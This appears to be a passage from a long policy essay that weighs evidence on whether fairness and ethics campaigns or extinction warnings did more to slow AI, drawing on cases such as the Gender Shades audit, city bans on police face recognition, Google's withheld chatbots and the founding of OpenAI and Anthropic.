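Commenters objected that the plan was dishonest. One wrote that if people who fear extinction became known for supporting rules on grounds they did not believe, nobody would trust what else they said, and their opponents would feel free to use the same tactics. Another disliked misrepresenting his real concerns but did care about bias and unemployment. He suggested presenting those problems without claiming that they were the only concern, while playing down how far extinction was the main one. That answers only part of the objection, because he would still be understating his biggest worry.

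Others thought the plan would not achieve its own aim. One feared that tying AI safety to "wokeness" would expose it to a political backlash. The fairness side did face a backlash when Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in federal purchasing in July 2025. On the effective altruism movement's forum, people replying to Norman Borlaug argued that responsible developers would lose the most time because they were the most likely to obey the rules. But one sceptic of extinction risk supported rules on the use of AI because of biased algorithms and predictive policing, so an alliance would not need to deceive everyone in it.

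The author later changed his mind about the method. In a comment about a year after he wrote *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy*, he said he had been emotional and had not thought carefully. He now preferred rules requiring that developers be able to interpret new systems and that the systems pass safety tests. Eventually he wanted a legal limit on the computing power used in training, which would fall over time to offset more efficient algorithms. These rules address the danger he was worried about, and the computing limit would act directly on frontier progress.

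Barnett (2022) gave a further reason to choose rules by their content in *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*. He argued that people who oppose AI on other grounds will only by coincidence support rules that reduce extinction risk, and that a badly chosen system of regulation may be hard to replace. For example, a committee on bias could approve a model that treats every race and sex alike but is also very good at breaking into computers. Barnett was writing about opponents of technology in general, but an alliance with fairness campaigners has the same problem.

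The idea of a broader alliance survives in a more open form in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. The article argues that protests about a future superintelligence attract only so many people, and that anger at powerful, unaccountable AI executives extends well beyond those who fear extinction. This article and the LessWrong proposal show that some people who want AI to slow down consider extinction too narrow a basis for a mass movement, but neither is evidence that concern about bias has slowed anything.

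### Why fairness work might not slow AI

Many critics of AI's present harms want AI used differently or less, and have no particular wish to slow research. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) call for more attention to the design and use of existing systems, and for institutions that can handle both present and new risks. They also ask whether a democratic majority anywhere wants anyone to build godlike AI. A government that put this question to a vote and respected a "no" would slow frontier AI development a great deal, so their programme could hurt developers, though it falls far short of a demand to stop training.

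Others who care about fairness distrust both pauses and laws. O'Reilly's *Pause AI* suggests that the 2023 pause letter might be a distraction from justice and fairness, and predicts that American legislators will produce either empty gestures or rules that hurt women and minorities.

Fairness work could even speed up AI. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI Bias Is Not Ideological. It's Science*, fewer women than men trust generative AI, and this lowers adoption. If bias is part of the reason, a company that fixes it gains customers, whose payments help fund the next model. This is plausible, but the difference in trust could also come from concerns about privacy or the kinds of work men and women do. Better evidence would be a company that reduced bias in its product and then gained more female users than a similar company that did not.

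Most bias rules also apply to organisations that use AI to decide whom to hire, lend to or arrest. A frontier developer earns money from many other uses, such as writing software, that seldom involve such decisions. Suppose, with invented figures, that these sensitive uses bring in 5% of a developer's revenue and that fairness campaigns cut that income by a fifth, so the developer loses 1% of its total revenue. If its training budget doubles every year but is always 1% smaller as a result, the developer reaches any given level of spending about five days late. The loss would be much larger if buyers in other sectors also became wary of AI.

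Companies can also respond to criticism by publishing principles and hiring an ethics team while keeping the original launch date, and later dismiss the team if it becomes a nuisance. The dismissals criticized in the World Economic Forum article fit this account, though they also suggest that some ethicists had become inconvenient. Developers can respond to extinction warnings in the same way, by setting up a safety team. In either case, the useful test is whether the team has ever postponed or stopped anything.

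### What each claim predicts

The two claims lead to different expectations about where delays should appear.

| Evidence | If extinction warnings slow AI more | If fairness campaigns slow AI more |
|---|---|---|
| Company decisions | Frontier developers postpone training and cite catastrophic risk in internal documents | Companies postpone or withdraw products that judge people and cite bias in internal documents |
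| Money and staff | Investors and researchers avoid frontier developers after prominent warnings | Investors and researchers avoid tools for hiring, lending and policing |
| Laws | Governments limit training, chips or data centres | Governments require audits or ban particular uses, and adoption falls where they enforce the rules |
| Comparison groups | Developers whose leaders take the warnings seriously fall behind similar developers | Cities or countries with active campaigns adopt the same products later than similar places |

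Weiss-Blatt and colleagues defend a version of the claim that fear of AI doom slows AI more. Their version would be doubtful if legislators heard warnings of doom for years and passed only mild rules. The claim that bias and fairness campaigns slow AI more would be doubtful if companies facing complaints about bias released their products as quickly as companies facing none. A delay that also affected similar products nobody had campaigned against would support neither claim.

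Both columns could be partly right, with fairness campaigns slowing adoption and extinction warnings slowing the development of frontier models. The answer would then depend on which kind of progress someone cares about, unless lost sales had reduced spending on training enough to slow frontier development too. Extinction warnings may also have sped up AI by attracting more money and talent than they drove away. If so, fairness campaigns would have slowed AI more even if their effect was close to zero.

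## Which products and research did ethics and fairness campaigns delay?

Fairness campaigns have restricted face recognition more than any other AI product. The software compares a photograph with a gallery of known faces, such as police mugshots, and returns the closest matches. The best-known evidence against it comes from a test of a related but different task.

### The Gender Shades audit

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial products that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. The products were Microsoft's, IBM's and Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii. Light-skinned people made up about 80% of one existing test set and 86% of another, so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three Nordic countries. A dermatologist assigned each person a definitive skin type on a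 six-point scale, and Buolamwini and Gebru counted the three darkest types as "darker".

The products were right about 88% to 94% of the time overall, but their accuracy differed greatly between groups. The table shows how often each product got a person's sex wrong.

| | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
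| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison using only the South African members, whose portraits were more similar in quality. Microsoft's software made no mistakes on the men or lighter-skinned women in this group, but it misclassified the gender of 23.8% of the darker-skinned women.

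These figures don't measure how often software mistakes one person for another, the error that gets someone wrongly arrested. People who cite them often miss the difference. *Facing the Facts* (Taliaferro, 2025), an undergraduate thesis on police face recognition, presents them as rates of misidentification. But identification software has a similar bias. It performs worse on women than on men and on Black people than on white people, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

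*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) examined what the three companies named in the first audit did next. All three released new versions within seven months, and by August 2018 their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. Amazon's software misjudged 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misjudged 22.5%, about the same as the three named companies' error rates before the audit.

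A rough comparison with Amazon and Kairos suggests that public criticism prompted the improvement. The comparison is not conclusive, because nobody had tested those two companies' software in 2017, and engineers who knew which portraits the auditors used could have tuned their software to those portraits. Still, the criticism seems to have sped up new versions of the product rather than delayed them, and the product stayed on sale.

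### Three companies stop selling to the police

On 8 June 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, IBM (2020) told members of Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose face recognition software and that it opposed using such technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. Meyer (2020), in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*, called IBM's withdrawal the boldest such move yet by a big technology company.

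Two days later Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, its face-matching service, to give Congress time to write rules. Groups that search for missing children and trafficking victims kept their access. The next day Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would not sell the technology to American police until a national law governed it (Vanian 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*). Microsoft also claimed that it had not been selling to them, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins list of companies banning facial recognition sales to US police*. If so, no police force lost access because of the pledge.

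Floyd's murder had nothing to do with the software's accuracy, so the timing makes a hidden technical reason unlikely. The timing also limits how much credit the auditors deserve. Their findings had been public for two years, and Amazon had disputed the ones about Rekognition. The companies acted when a mass movement against racist policing made police contracts embarrassing. Without the earlier research they might have chosen a different response, but the research alone had not been enough to make them act.

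The three pledges have held up unevenly. In 2021 Amazon extended its moratorium "until further notice" without giving a reason, according to Engadget's *Amazon extends ban on police use of its facial recognition software*. In 2024 the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Amazon's Rekognition, but neither Amazon nor the department would tell FedScoop whether it involved facial recognition, according to *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool*. Microsoft extended its ban that year by barring American police from using OpenAI's models for facial recognition through its cloud service, according to beSpacific's *Microsoft bans US police departments from using enterprise AI tool*.

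IBM returned to the market within about three years with a contract to build a biometric system for the British Home Office, Wilding reported in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*. The contract is worth £54.7 million and covers passports, visas and police investigations. Critics called it a breach of the 2020 promise, and the dispute centred on what "general purpose" meant, according to Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and ‘general purpose’ fear*.

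Police could buy face recognition from other companies throughout. Meyer and Murray (2020) noted that week, in *U.S. tech firms are pausing facial recognition, but that creates a problem*, that Smith himself had raised the problem that a pause by some companies leaves the market to others. Clearview AI, which matches faces against photographs collected from social media, went on seeking police customers, and so did the established suppliers Idemia and Motorola Solutions. The pledges limited the release of three companies' products, but they affected adoption only if some police forces went without the technology because their preferred supplier had stopped selling it. No one appears to have counted how many did.

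### City bans and their reversal

San Francisco banned its police and other city agencies from using face recognition in May 2019. ITIF objected that good oversight would be enough, as Fortune (2019) reported. A year later, ITIF (2020) argued that bans could make policing less fair, because people are bad at recognising faces of another race and the best software is much more accurate. About two dozen American states and localities had passed restrictions by the end of 2021.

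The movement to ban facial recognition then stalled. Biometric Update counted roughly 18 city bans by the end of 2020, five more in 2021, and none in 2022 or 2023. *U.S. Cities Are Backing Off Banning Facial Recognition as Crime Rises* (Insurance Journal, 2022) describes how several governments also retreated. Virginia replaced its ban after a year, Vermont made an exception for child sex crimes, and California's ban on face recognition in police body cameras was due to expire on a date set by legislators. In New Orleans, where homicides had risen 67% in two years, the city council voted in July 2022 to let the police use the technology again under new rules. The Security Industry Association welcomed the change in *As Cities Face Violent Crime Surge, Tide Is Changing* (2022). In 2024, San Francisco's voters gave their police more freedom to use surveillance technology (Kennedy, 2024).

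Crime and lobbying drove much of this, but so did better software. Federal tests showed large gains in accuracy, and one found little variation by skin tone or sex, though another agency reported that major products still failed disproportionately on African Americans. Virginia's new law lets police use any product that scores at least 98% in a federal test with minimal differences between groups. Once companies could meet a standard like this, the objection that their products were inaccurate or biased became much weaker.

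The bans also had gaps while they lasted. The Markup (2021) found that police in Madison, Wisconsin, could use face recognition supplied by a private business, and that the rules in Easthampton, Massachusetts, allowed evidence from other police agencies. Austin's officers got the results of at least 13 searches from a neighbouring force after the city's ban, according to a Washington Post investigation excerpted in Slashdot's *Police Found Ways to Use Facial Recognition Tech*.

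Repealing the ban on police use of face recognition changed little in New Orleans. In the nine months from October 2022, the city's police used the technology 13 times and made no arrests as a result. At that rate, the ban would have prevented a few dozen searches at most, although the new rules may have discouraged officers from using it more.

### Face recognition in 2026

Police use of face recognition has probably grown since the bans. In 2020, 54 of 268 American cities in one sample (20%) used the technology. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that the share was 32% in 2025, but the range is wide, from 25% to 56%, because no count exists after 2020. The Federation of American Scientists puts the figure lower, at 10% of police departments, perhaps because it includes small ones. FedScoop reports that the FBI's uses of AI rose from 19 in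 2024 to 50 in 2025, some of them for face recognition.

Rules short of a ban have become common. By early 2025, 15 states had laws on police face recognition, according to *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025). Before buying any software, Lawton, Oklahoma, adopted a policy that forbids arrests based on a match alone and requires a case number for every search, according to Biometric Update's *Police policy on facial recognition use earns OK in Lawton*. Such rules can help a purchase go ahead, but they can also leave a tool nearly unused. Police in Detroit, where false matches led to several wrongful arrests, ran only nine searches in 2025, one of which produced a lead, according to Biometric Update.

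Local campaigns can still stop police from using facial recognition. On 5 February 2026, opponents spoke for more than three hours at a meeting of Milwaukee's Fire and Police Commission, where commissioners learned that the police were still asking other agencies to run facial recognition searches for them. The next day the police department banned the practice and dropped its plan to buy a system. Jannene (2026), in *Facing Pushback, MPD Halts Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, reports that commissioners had openly discussed ordering the chief to stop.

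Milwaukee is the clearest case of a campaign reducing adoption. The police department said it still thought the technology was useful but was giving it up because of public concern, so technical failure probably didn't drive the decision. It is harder to judge how much of that concern was about bias. According to *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee* (Morales and Gutierrez, 2026), campaigners stressed that almost every known wrongful arrest from a false match had involved a Black person. Others at the meeting objected to mass surveillance, and the police alluded to "national circumstances".

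Ethics campaigns have since opposed a related technology, the automatic licence-plate reader, mainly over surveillance and less over bias. Tempe, Arizona, banned these cameras in October 2026 after reports that police elsewhere had misused them, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Tempe becomes first Arizona city to ban automated license plate reader cameras* (2026). A San Diego council committee voted the same month to turn off the city's cameras, and KPBS's *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock ALPR* (2026) links the growing scrutiny to the federal crackdown on immigration.

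Businesses have faced fewer bans. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) records that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in over 200 stores to spot suspected shoplifters, and stopped in 2020 after a Reuters investigation. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission barred the chain from using it for five years, in part because false matches were more common in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. After paying $650 million to settle a privacy lawsuit, Facebook shut down its photo-tagging system in 2021, citing public concern and unclear regulation. Its parent company began testing face recognition again in 2024 to catch advertisements that misuse celebrities' faces.

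Campaigners slowed the spread of face recognition among some police forces and shops, but overall demand for the technology hardly suffered. The Federation of American Scientists puts the world market at almost nine billion dollars in 2025 and estimates that 131 million Americans use face recognition every day, mostly to unlock phones and banking apps. The technology also kept improving, and in some tests under controlled conditions, error rates have roughly halved every two years.

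### Studies of the bans

Studies of crime after face recognition bans give indirect evidence of whether the bans changed police work. Kim and Joo (2025), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement*, found that police solved a significantly smaller share of crimes after full bans, and that the fall was uniform across races and sexes. If that is right, officers must have relied on the technology before the bans. That is hard to reconcile with the 13 searches in nine months in New Orleans or the nine in a year in Detroit, unless police in the cities with bans had used it far more.

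Taliaferro compared crime in the eight Massachusetts municipalities that passed bans between June 2019 and December 2021 with crime in places without bans. Most types of crime showed no statistically significant change. Property damage rose after the bans and car theft fell, but one or two such results can appear by chance when a study compares many crimes, and the pandemic disrupted crime in the same years.

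In the same 268 cities, homicide and other serious violence fell where police adopted face recognition, and racial disparities in arrests for violent offences did not grow, according to a study summarized by the German crime prevention congress, Deutscher Präventionstag, in *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025). Police departments that buy this software may buy other equipment at the same time, so the software's own effect is hard to isolate.

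The published research on crime doesn't show how the bans affected searches or suppliers. A direct test would compare the number of searches in cities with and without bans, including searches that neighbouring forces run on request. A study of the suppliers could measure whether the bans reduced their sales or research budgets.

### Chatbots and image generators

Large technology companies also held back generative AI, which produces text or pictures on request. The table lists four well-known cases.

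| Product | What the company did | Reason it gave | Length of the delay | Rival product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbots | Described one called Meena in January 2020 but kept it from the public | Safety and bias | 38 months, until Google opened Bard in March 2023 | OpenAI's ChatGPT, November 2022 |
| Google's Imagen, an image generator | Described it in May 2022 but released neither the model nor a public demonstration | Misuse, stereotypes and offensive training data | About a year, until Google offered it to cloud customers | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 |
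| Meta's Galactica, a model for scientific writing | Withdrew the public demonstration in November 2022, after three days | Feedback from the research community | Permanent | ChatGPT, 13 days later |
| Images of people in Google's Gemini | Suspended the feature in February 2024 | Inaccurate historical pictures | Six months, for paying users | OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and Midjourney, both already available |

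Google's chatbots are the most important example. Two of the engineers who built them, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, pressed for a public release. Executives refused, saying the system did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2023. Both engineers left in 2021 to found their own chatbot company. In December 2022, after ChatGPT's release, Google's Jeff Dean told staff that the company had to move more cautiously than a start-up because it had more reputation to lose. He mentioned false statements as well as bias.

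Google executives cited fairness internally as one reason for delay, but the company also had commercial reasons. A chatbot that answered questions directly threatened its search advertising, and each answer cost more to produce than a page of links. Concern about bias could therefore have been a convenient justification for waiting. No rival without a search business faced the same choice with the same technology, so it is hard to tell how much each motive contributed.

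The delay affected release much more than frontier progress. Google kept training larger models in private, including PaLM in 2022, which was about three times the size of OpenAI's GPT-3. If Google could have launched its 2021 model, LaMDA, that year, the public may have had to wait a year or more for a good chatbot. But Google's hesitation also let OpenAI take the lead, and the race that followed brought money into the whole industry. If Google had launched first, ChatGPT might have alarmed competitors less. Google's caution could therefore have slowed AI until November 2022, when ChatGPT launched, and sped it up afterwards.

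Google was more explicit about bias with Imagen. Its researchers wrote that the model tended to produce lighter-skinned people and to match occupations to Western gender stereotypes, and that its training data included pornography and racist slurs. Withholding the model did very little to delay public access to similar tools. OpenAI was already testing DALL-E 2 with selected users, and within three months the start-up Stability AI had put Stable Diffusion online for anyone to download and modify.

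Galactica's critics were mostly scientists, who complained mainly that it made up facts and references in a confident academic style. Some also got it to write racist text. Meta took down the public demonstration in response, but researchers could still download the model, so only the public lost access. ChatGPT was more useful and also invented references, and OpenAI left it running despite the same criticism.

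Gemini's case is different because the complaints came largely from opponents of fairness work. Users found that Gemini drew Black and Asian people as German soldiers from 1943, and some said it refused to draw white people. Google said it had adjusted the system to show a range of people but had failed to exclude requests where a range made no sense. Fairness campaigns contributed to this, since the adjustment addressed an old complaint that image generators defaulted to white faces. But Google suspended the feature because of a backlash against that adjustment. It kept the rest of Gemini available and kept releasing new models during the six-month suspension.

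### Ethics review at conferences

Campaigners for research ethics had more success in changing what scientists must write than what they study. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, began requiring each paper to include a statement of its broader impact on society, including possible harms. Reviewers could also refer papers to ethics specialists. The organisers received more than 9,400 submissions that year and rejected four on ethical grounds.

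A year later the conference's organizers replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist, and reviewers flagged about 3% of roughly 9,100 submissions for ethics review. A flag usually led to advice or a request for changes. The conference received more than 21,000 submissions in 2025, so the procedure evidently did not discourage many people from doing machine learning research. It may have deterred a few from starting projects they expected reviewers to dislike, which rejection figures would not show.

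Even a rejected paper can have influence, because researchers usually put their work online before a conference decides whether to accept it. Companies can also use their own results without publishing them. Conference reviewers therefore have little power over frontier developers, who publish less about their best models than they did in 2020.

Withdrawing data is a stronger measure in principle, because developers cannot train a model on images they cannot get. In 2019 Microsoft deleted MS-Celeb-1M, a dataset of ten million photographs of about 100,000 people, after the artist Adam Harvey publicised that many of the people pictured had not consented. Copies were already in circulation, and the Federation of American Scientists still cites the dataset as an example of what academics use to train face recognition.

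### Timnit Gebru and the ethics teams

In late 2020 Timnit Gebru, the co-author of *Gender Shades*, co-led an AI ethics team at Google. She and colleagues inside and outside the company had written a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It criticised the models' energy use and the prejudice they absorb from internet text. Managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names. She set conditions for staying, and the company ended her employment in December. Google called this a resignation, while Gebru called it a dismissal. Jeff Dean said the paper ignored too much relevant research.

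More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest letter. In February 2021 Google also dismissed the team's other head, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had broken its rules on confidential files. The paper came out in March anyway, as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, and became one of the most cited criticisms of language models.

Google tried to hold up fairness research in this dispute. There is no sign that its own models were delayed as a result, since it announced LaMDA two months after the paper appeared and PaLM about a year later. The affair may have made executives more nervous about releasing a chatbot that could say something racist, which would fit their refusal to launch one in 2021, but this is a guess without internal documents that mention it.

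Other companies later cut their ethics staff. Twitter dismissed most of its algorithmic fairness team in November 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought the company. Meta broke up its responsible AI team a year later and moved most of its members to generative AI.

Microsoft's case is the most informative because the newsletter Platformer obtained a recording of an internal meeting. The company's ethics and society team had about 30 members in 2020. In October 2022 Microsoft cut it to seven, and an executive explained that senior management wanted to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. Microsoft dissolved the rest of the team in March 2023 but kept a separate office that sets policy on responsible AI.

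The executive was not speaking for publication, so his remark is good evidence that speed mattered to Microsoft's managers, but it is weaker evidence about whether the team had been slowing them down. The team had warned that an image generator could hurt artists' livelihoods by copying their styles, and had suggested ways to prevent this, but it did not stop Microsoft from launching a test version. Employees told Platformer that this version had none of the suggested measures, while Microsoft said it had changed the product in response to the team's concerns.

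### Project Maven

Google supplied some of the software for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to find people and vehicles in drone footage. Employees protested in 2018 because they objected to military work, not because of bias. More than 3,000 signed a letter in April saying the company should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. It then published AI principles that included a promise not to build AI for weapons.

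The evidence that the protest led to Google's withdrawal is unusually strong. Google had no publicly known technical difficulty with the work, and its managers announced the withdrawal to their own staff. The project continued with other suppliers, and in 2024 the data company Palantir won a contract worth up to $480 million for its successor system. The employees changed who did the work, and perhaps how well it went in the first year or two, but they did not keep the technology from the armed forces. They did not try to slow AI in general, and Google's civilian research continued as before.

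Google kept its pledge on weapons for more than six years before removing it in February 2025. At the time, two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to protect national security. That July, the Pentagon awarded Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

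## Did warnings of doom draw money and talent into AI?

People who feared that AI could destroy humanity founded OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, three of the four companies that won Pentagon contracts in July 2025. Others with the same fear invested early in DeepMind, which the fourth company, Google, bought in 2014. In January 2016, when ITIF announced the winner of its 2015 Luddite Award, it predicted that panic about an AI apocalypse could discourage public and private investment. The history of these companies fits poorly with that prediction, and some critics now think the warnings sped AI up.

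### Investment and research since 2015

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey, tracks worldwide corporate investment in AI companies. The total combines takeovers, minority stakes, public share offerings and private investment such as venture capital.

| Year | Total, billions of US dollars | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 25.4 | +34% |
| 2016 | 33.8 | +33% |
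| 2017 | 53.7 | +59% |
| 2018 | 79.6 | +48% |
| 2019 | 103.3 | +30% |
| 2020 | 221.9 | +115% |
| 2021 | 360.7 | +63% |
| 2022 | 253.3 | −30% |
| 2023 | 201.0 | −21% |
| 2024 | 253.0 | +26% |
| 2025 | 581.7 | +130% |

ITIF made its announcement at the start of 2016. AI investment grew about as fast that year as it had in 2015, and it grew faster in the next two years. By 2025, total investment was 23 times its 2015 level. Private investment alone rose from about $151.5 billion in 2024 to $344.7 billion in 2025.

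The total fell only in 2022 and 2023. The larger fall was in 2022, when interest rates rose steeply and before the best-known extinction letters came out in 2023. Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026), which presents a similar series, warns that interest rates and investors' mood affect such totals for reasons unrelated to AI. A few very large deals can also cause big swings. In 2025 there were 28 private investments of more than a billion dollars, compared with 15 in 2024.

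These figures rule out a collapse in investment, but a small drag could easily go unnoticed. Between 2015 and 2025 the total grew by an average of about 37% a year. If fear of AI took two percentage points off that growth every year, then without it investment in 2025 would have been about $670 billion, roughly $90 billion more than it was. Nobody could detect an effect of that size, whether a drag or a boost, in a series whose yearly change ranges from −30% to +130%.

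The series also tests only part of ITIF's prediction, because it leaves out public money. Chinese state funds alone put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. The series also omits large technology companies' spending on their own research and data centres, but counts takeovers in full even when they only change who owns a company.

Research output also grew. Stanford HAI counted about 102,000 English-language AI publications in computer science in 2013 and about 258,000 in 2024. Growth had slowed to 6.3% by 2024, but this is poor evidence that fear was driving scientists away. Researchers who join a secretive company and stop publishing are no longer counted, even if they are doing more to advance AI than before.

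### The case that the warnings backfired

Anyone who warns that superintelligent AI could kill everyone is also claiming that people can build it and that it would be immensely powerful. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) argues that software entrepreneurs believed this part of the message and set to work, so the campaigners hastened the AI development they wanted to slow. He studies industrial economics and sees no good reason to expect superintelligence soon, so he doesn't accuse them of bringing on the end of the world.

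Landau-Taylor says the people warning of AI doom supplied money and staff as well as inspiration. Many of them belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and came to treat AI as one of the gravest dangers. From 2015, its leaders invited the heads of AI laboratories to speak and recruit at the movement's conferences. Support for this became contentious in 2022, when prominent members began to criticise the laboratories in public. Landau-Taylor believes that a substantial fraction of the laboratories' best researchers were recruited this way, but he gives no count.

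He also thinks the result was foreseeable. In 2013 he asked two leading campaigners whether publicity about the danger might inspire people to speed up the research. By his account, both agreed that it might, and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the harm. He and others had imagined a race between nations and had not expected American companies to race each other for profit.

Landau-Taylor expects campaigners to repeat the mistake with governments. He argues that if they persuade the US government that AI will decide humanity's future, it will fund military research, as it has with other powerful technologies, and the same scientists will move to military laboratories. The Pentagon has bought more AI since he wrote, but private companies still develop the frontier models. His forecast could also come true for reasons unrelated to the warnings, since the Pentagon was running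 Project Maven years before most politicians had heard much about extinction.

### DeepMind

Extinction warnings influenced DeepMind most clearly through its investors. Jaan Tallinn, who had made a fortune from Skype, was sceptical of the danger until March 2009, when he spent four hours with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had founded an institute to study the risks of superhuman AI. Tallinn became an early backer and board member of DeepMind. He said in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023) that he wanted "to displace money that doesn't care". According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, he also wanted a say in companies that might take too much risk.

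The New Statesman (2025) reports that Peter Thiel, another early investor, had helped fund Yudkowsky's institute. Landau-Taylor says Thiel met one of DeepMind's founders at an institute event. Alton also writes in *The end is nigh* that Yudkowsky helped introduce the founders to their first funder. The introduction is not evidence that Thiel invested out of fear, and he has since said that regulating AI hastens the Antichrist.

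DeepMind's founders had other reasons to build AI. TIME describes their mission in 2010 as developing AGI and using it to solve humanity's problems. Shane Legg, one of the founders, was interested in that goal several years before the company existed, having come up with the term AGI independently in 2002. He was also worried about safety and later led DeepMind's technical work on it. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a biography of co-founder Demis Hassabis, told Mounk in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence* that Legg and Hassabis met at a lecture on safety. The warnings helped the founders find each other and their investors, but ambition seems to have mattered at least as much in their decision to build AI.

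### OpenAI

In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Three months later he told Elon Musk in an email that almost certainly nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes the message, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

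Altman's email to Musk is good evidence because he did not write it for publication, but it is imperfect because he wanted Musk's support and knew what Musk feared. It also shows that belief in the danger led to a new company only because Altman also believed that AI was inevitable and that Google was the wrong company to build it.

Some of the founders' fears were about particular people. Two founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, recalled Musk's concern that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship". Musk has also said he backed OpenAI because Larry Page, a founder of Google, did not take safety seriously enough. A dictator who controls AI is a different danger from AI that nobody controls, and Musk might have wanted a rival to Google even if he had never heard that AI could escape human control.

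The emails and the blog post are better evidence of what Altman was thinking in 2015 than his best-known remark on the subject. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI and had been "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, a phrase that Alton quotes. Campaigners' opponents often treat this as a confession, but he was writing in public, more than seven years after OpenAI was founded, about a man who thought companies like his would get everyone killed. He may have meant it sincerely and also enjoyed the irony.

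OpenAI's first money came partly from donors worried about AI doom. It announced $1 billion in commitments, but the non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others, according to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism, directed $30 million to it in 2017 and received a seat on its board, so Musk and Open Philanthropy may have provided around half of the total. Musk also helped attract researchers, as Altman acknowledged in Fortune (2023). In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion, far more than all the donors combined.

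### Anthropic and xAI

Dario Amodei, who had helped drive the language model work at OpenAI that led to ChatGPT, left with several colleagues in 2021 to found Anthropic. People familiar with the decision told Semafor that the group thought OpenAI was not focused enough on safety. Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round, which raised $124 million. He welcomed a company focused on safety, but he also thought at the time that "this is proliferation", because another competitor might speed up development.

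The cryptocurrency exchange FTX later invested $500 million in Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, was effective altruism's second-largest donor until his arrest for fraud. Worried investors were very important to Anthropic at first, but they were a tiny part of the industry. Tallinn's round was worth about 0.03% of all corporate AI investment in 2021. By September 2025, when Anthropic raised $13 billion in a single round, it had long been able to attract investors who only wanted a return.

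By April 2023 Tallinn had concluded that his plan to make AI safer by investing in it had failed. He was disappointed that Anthropic and other labs he had funded would not sign the letter calling for a six-month pause. Musk did sign it, and four months later he launched xAI with staff hired from Google, DeepMind and Microsoft. If fear of AI was among his reasons, it helped lead him to hire people for frontier development during the pause he had called for.

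According to Mallaby, each new laboratory in these stories began with the idea that it would be safer than the last. Extinction warnings can create competitors in this way because someone who believes that AI is both dangerous and inevitable has a reason to build it before a less careful person does. The new company then gives the next worried founder a reason to start another.

### Would the race have happened anyway?

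The founders' statements and the record of their investments support the first steps of Landau-Taylor's argument. The rest is conjecture, because nobody has shown how much later these companies would have appeared without the warnings, or how much more slowly AI would have progressed as a result.

Most of what made the race possible had little to do with fear. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network that Sutskever helped build, was far better than earlier software at recognising objects in pictures, and large companies began hiring researchers who understood the method. The cost of computation on graphics processors, the chips that train such networks, has fallen by more than 99% since 2006, according to Stanford HAI. The internet supplied the text and pictures. A company that could combine these resources had a good chance of making money, whatever its founders thought about extinction.

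Chatbots might also have reached the public without OpenAI. The two engineers who left Google in 2021, after it refused to release their chatbot, opened their own chatbot service to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. That service did not set off the same race, so OpenAI probably did bring forward the rush of products and money that followed ChatGPT, but it is unclear whether it did so by months or years.

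The strongest evidence for Landau-Taylor's view concerns the early years. Fortune (2025) reports that Altman said it was "impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014", and that people were afraid to talk to him about starting a company to build it. When so few people take a project seriously, one willing investor or a conference where believers can meet may make a large difference. But if DeepMind could have found other backers within a few months, Tallinn and Thiel sped it up by those few months at most. Records of how many investors had already turned the company down would help settle this.

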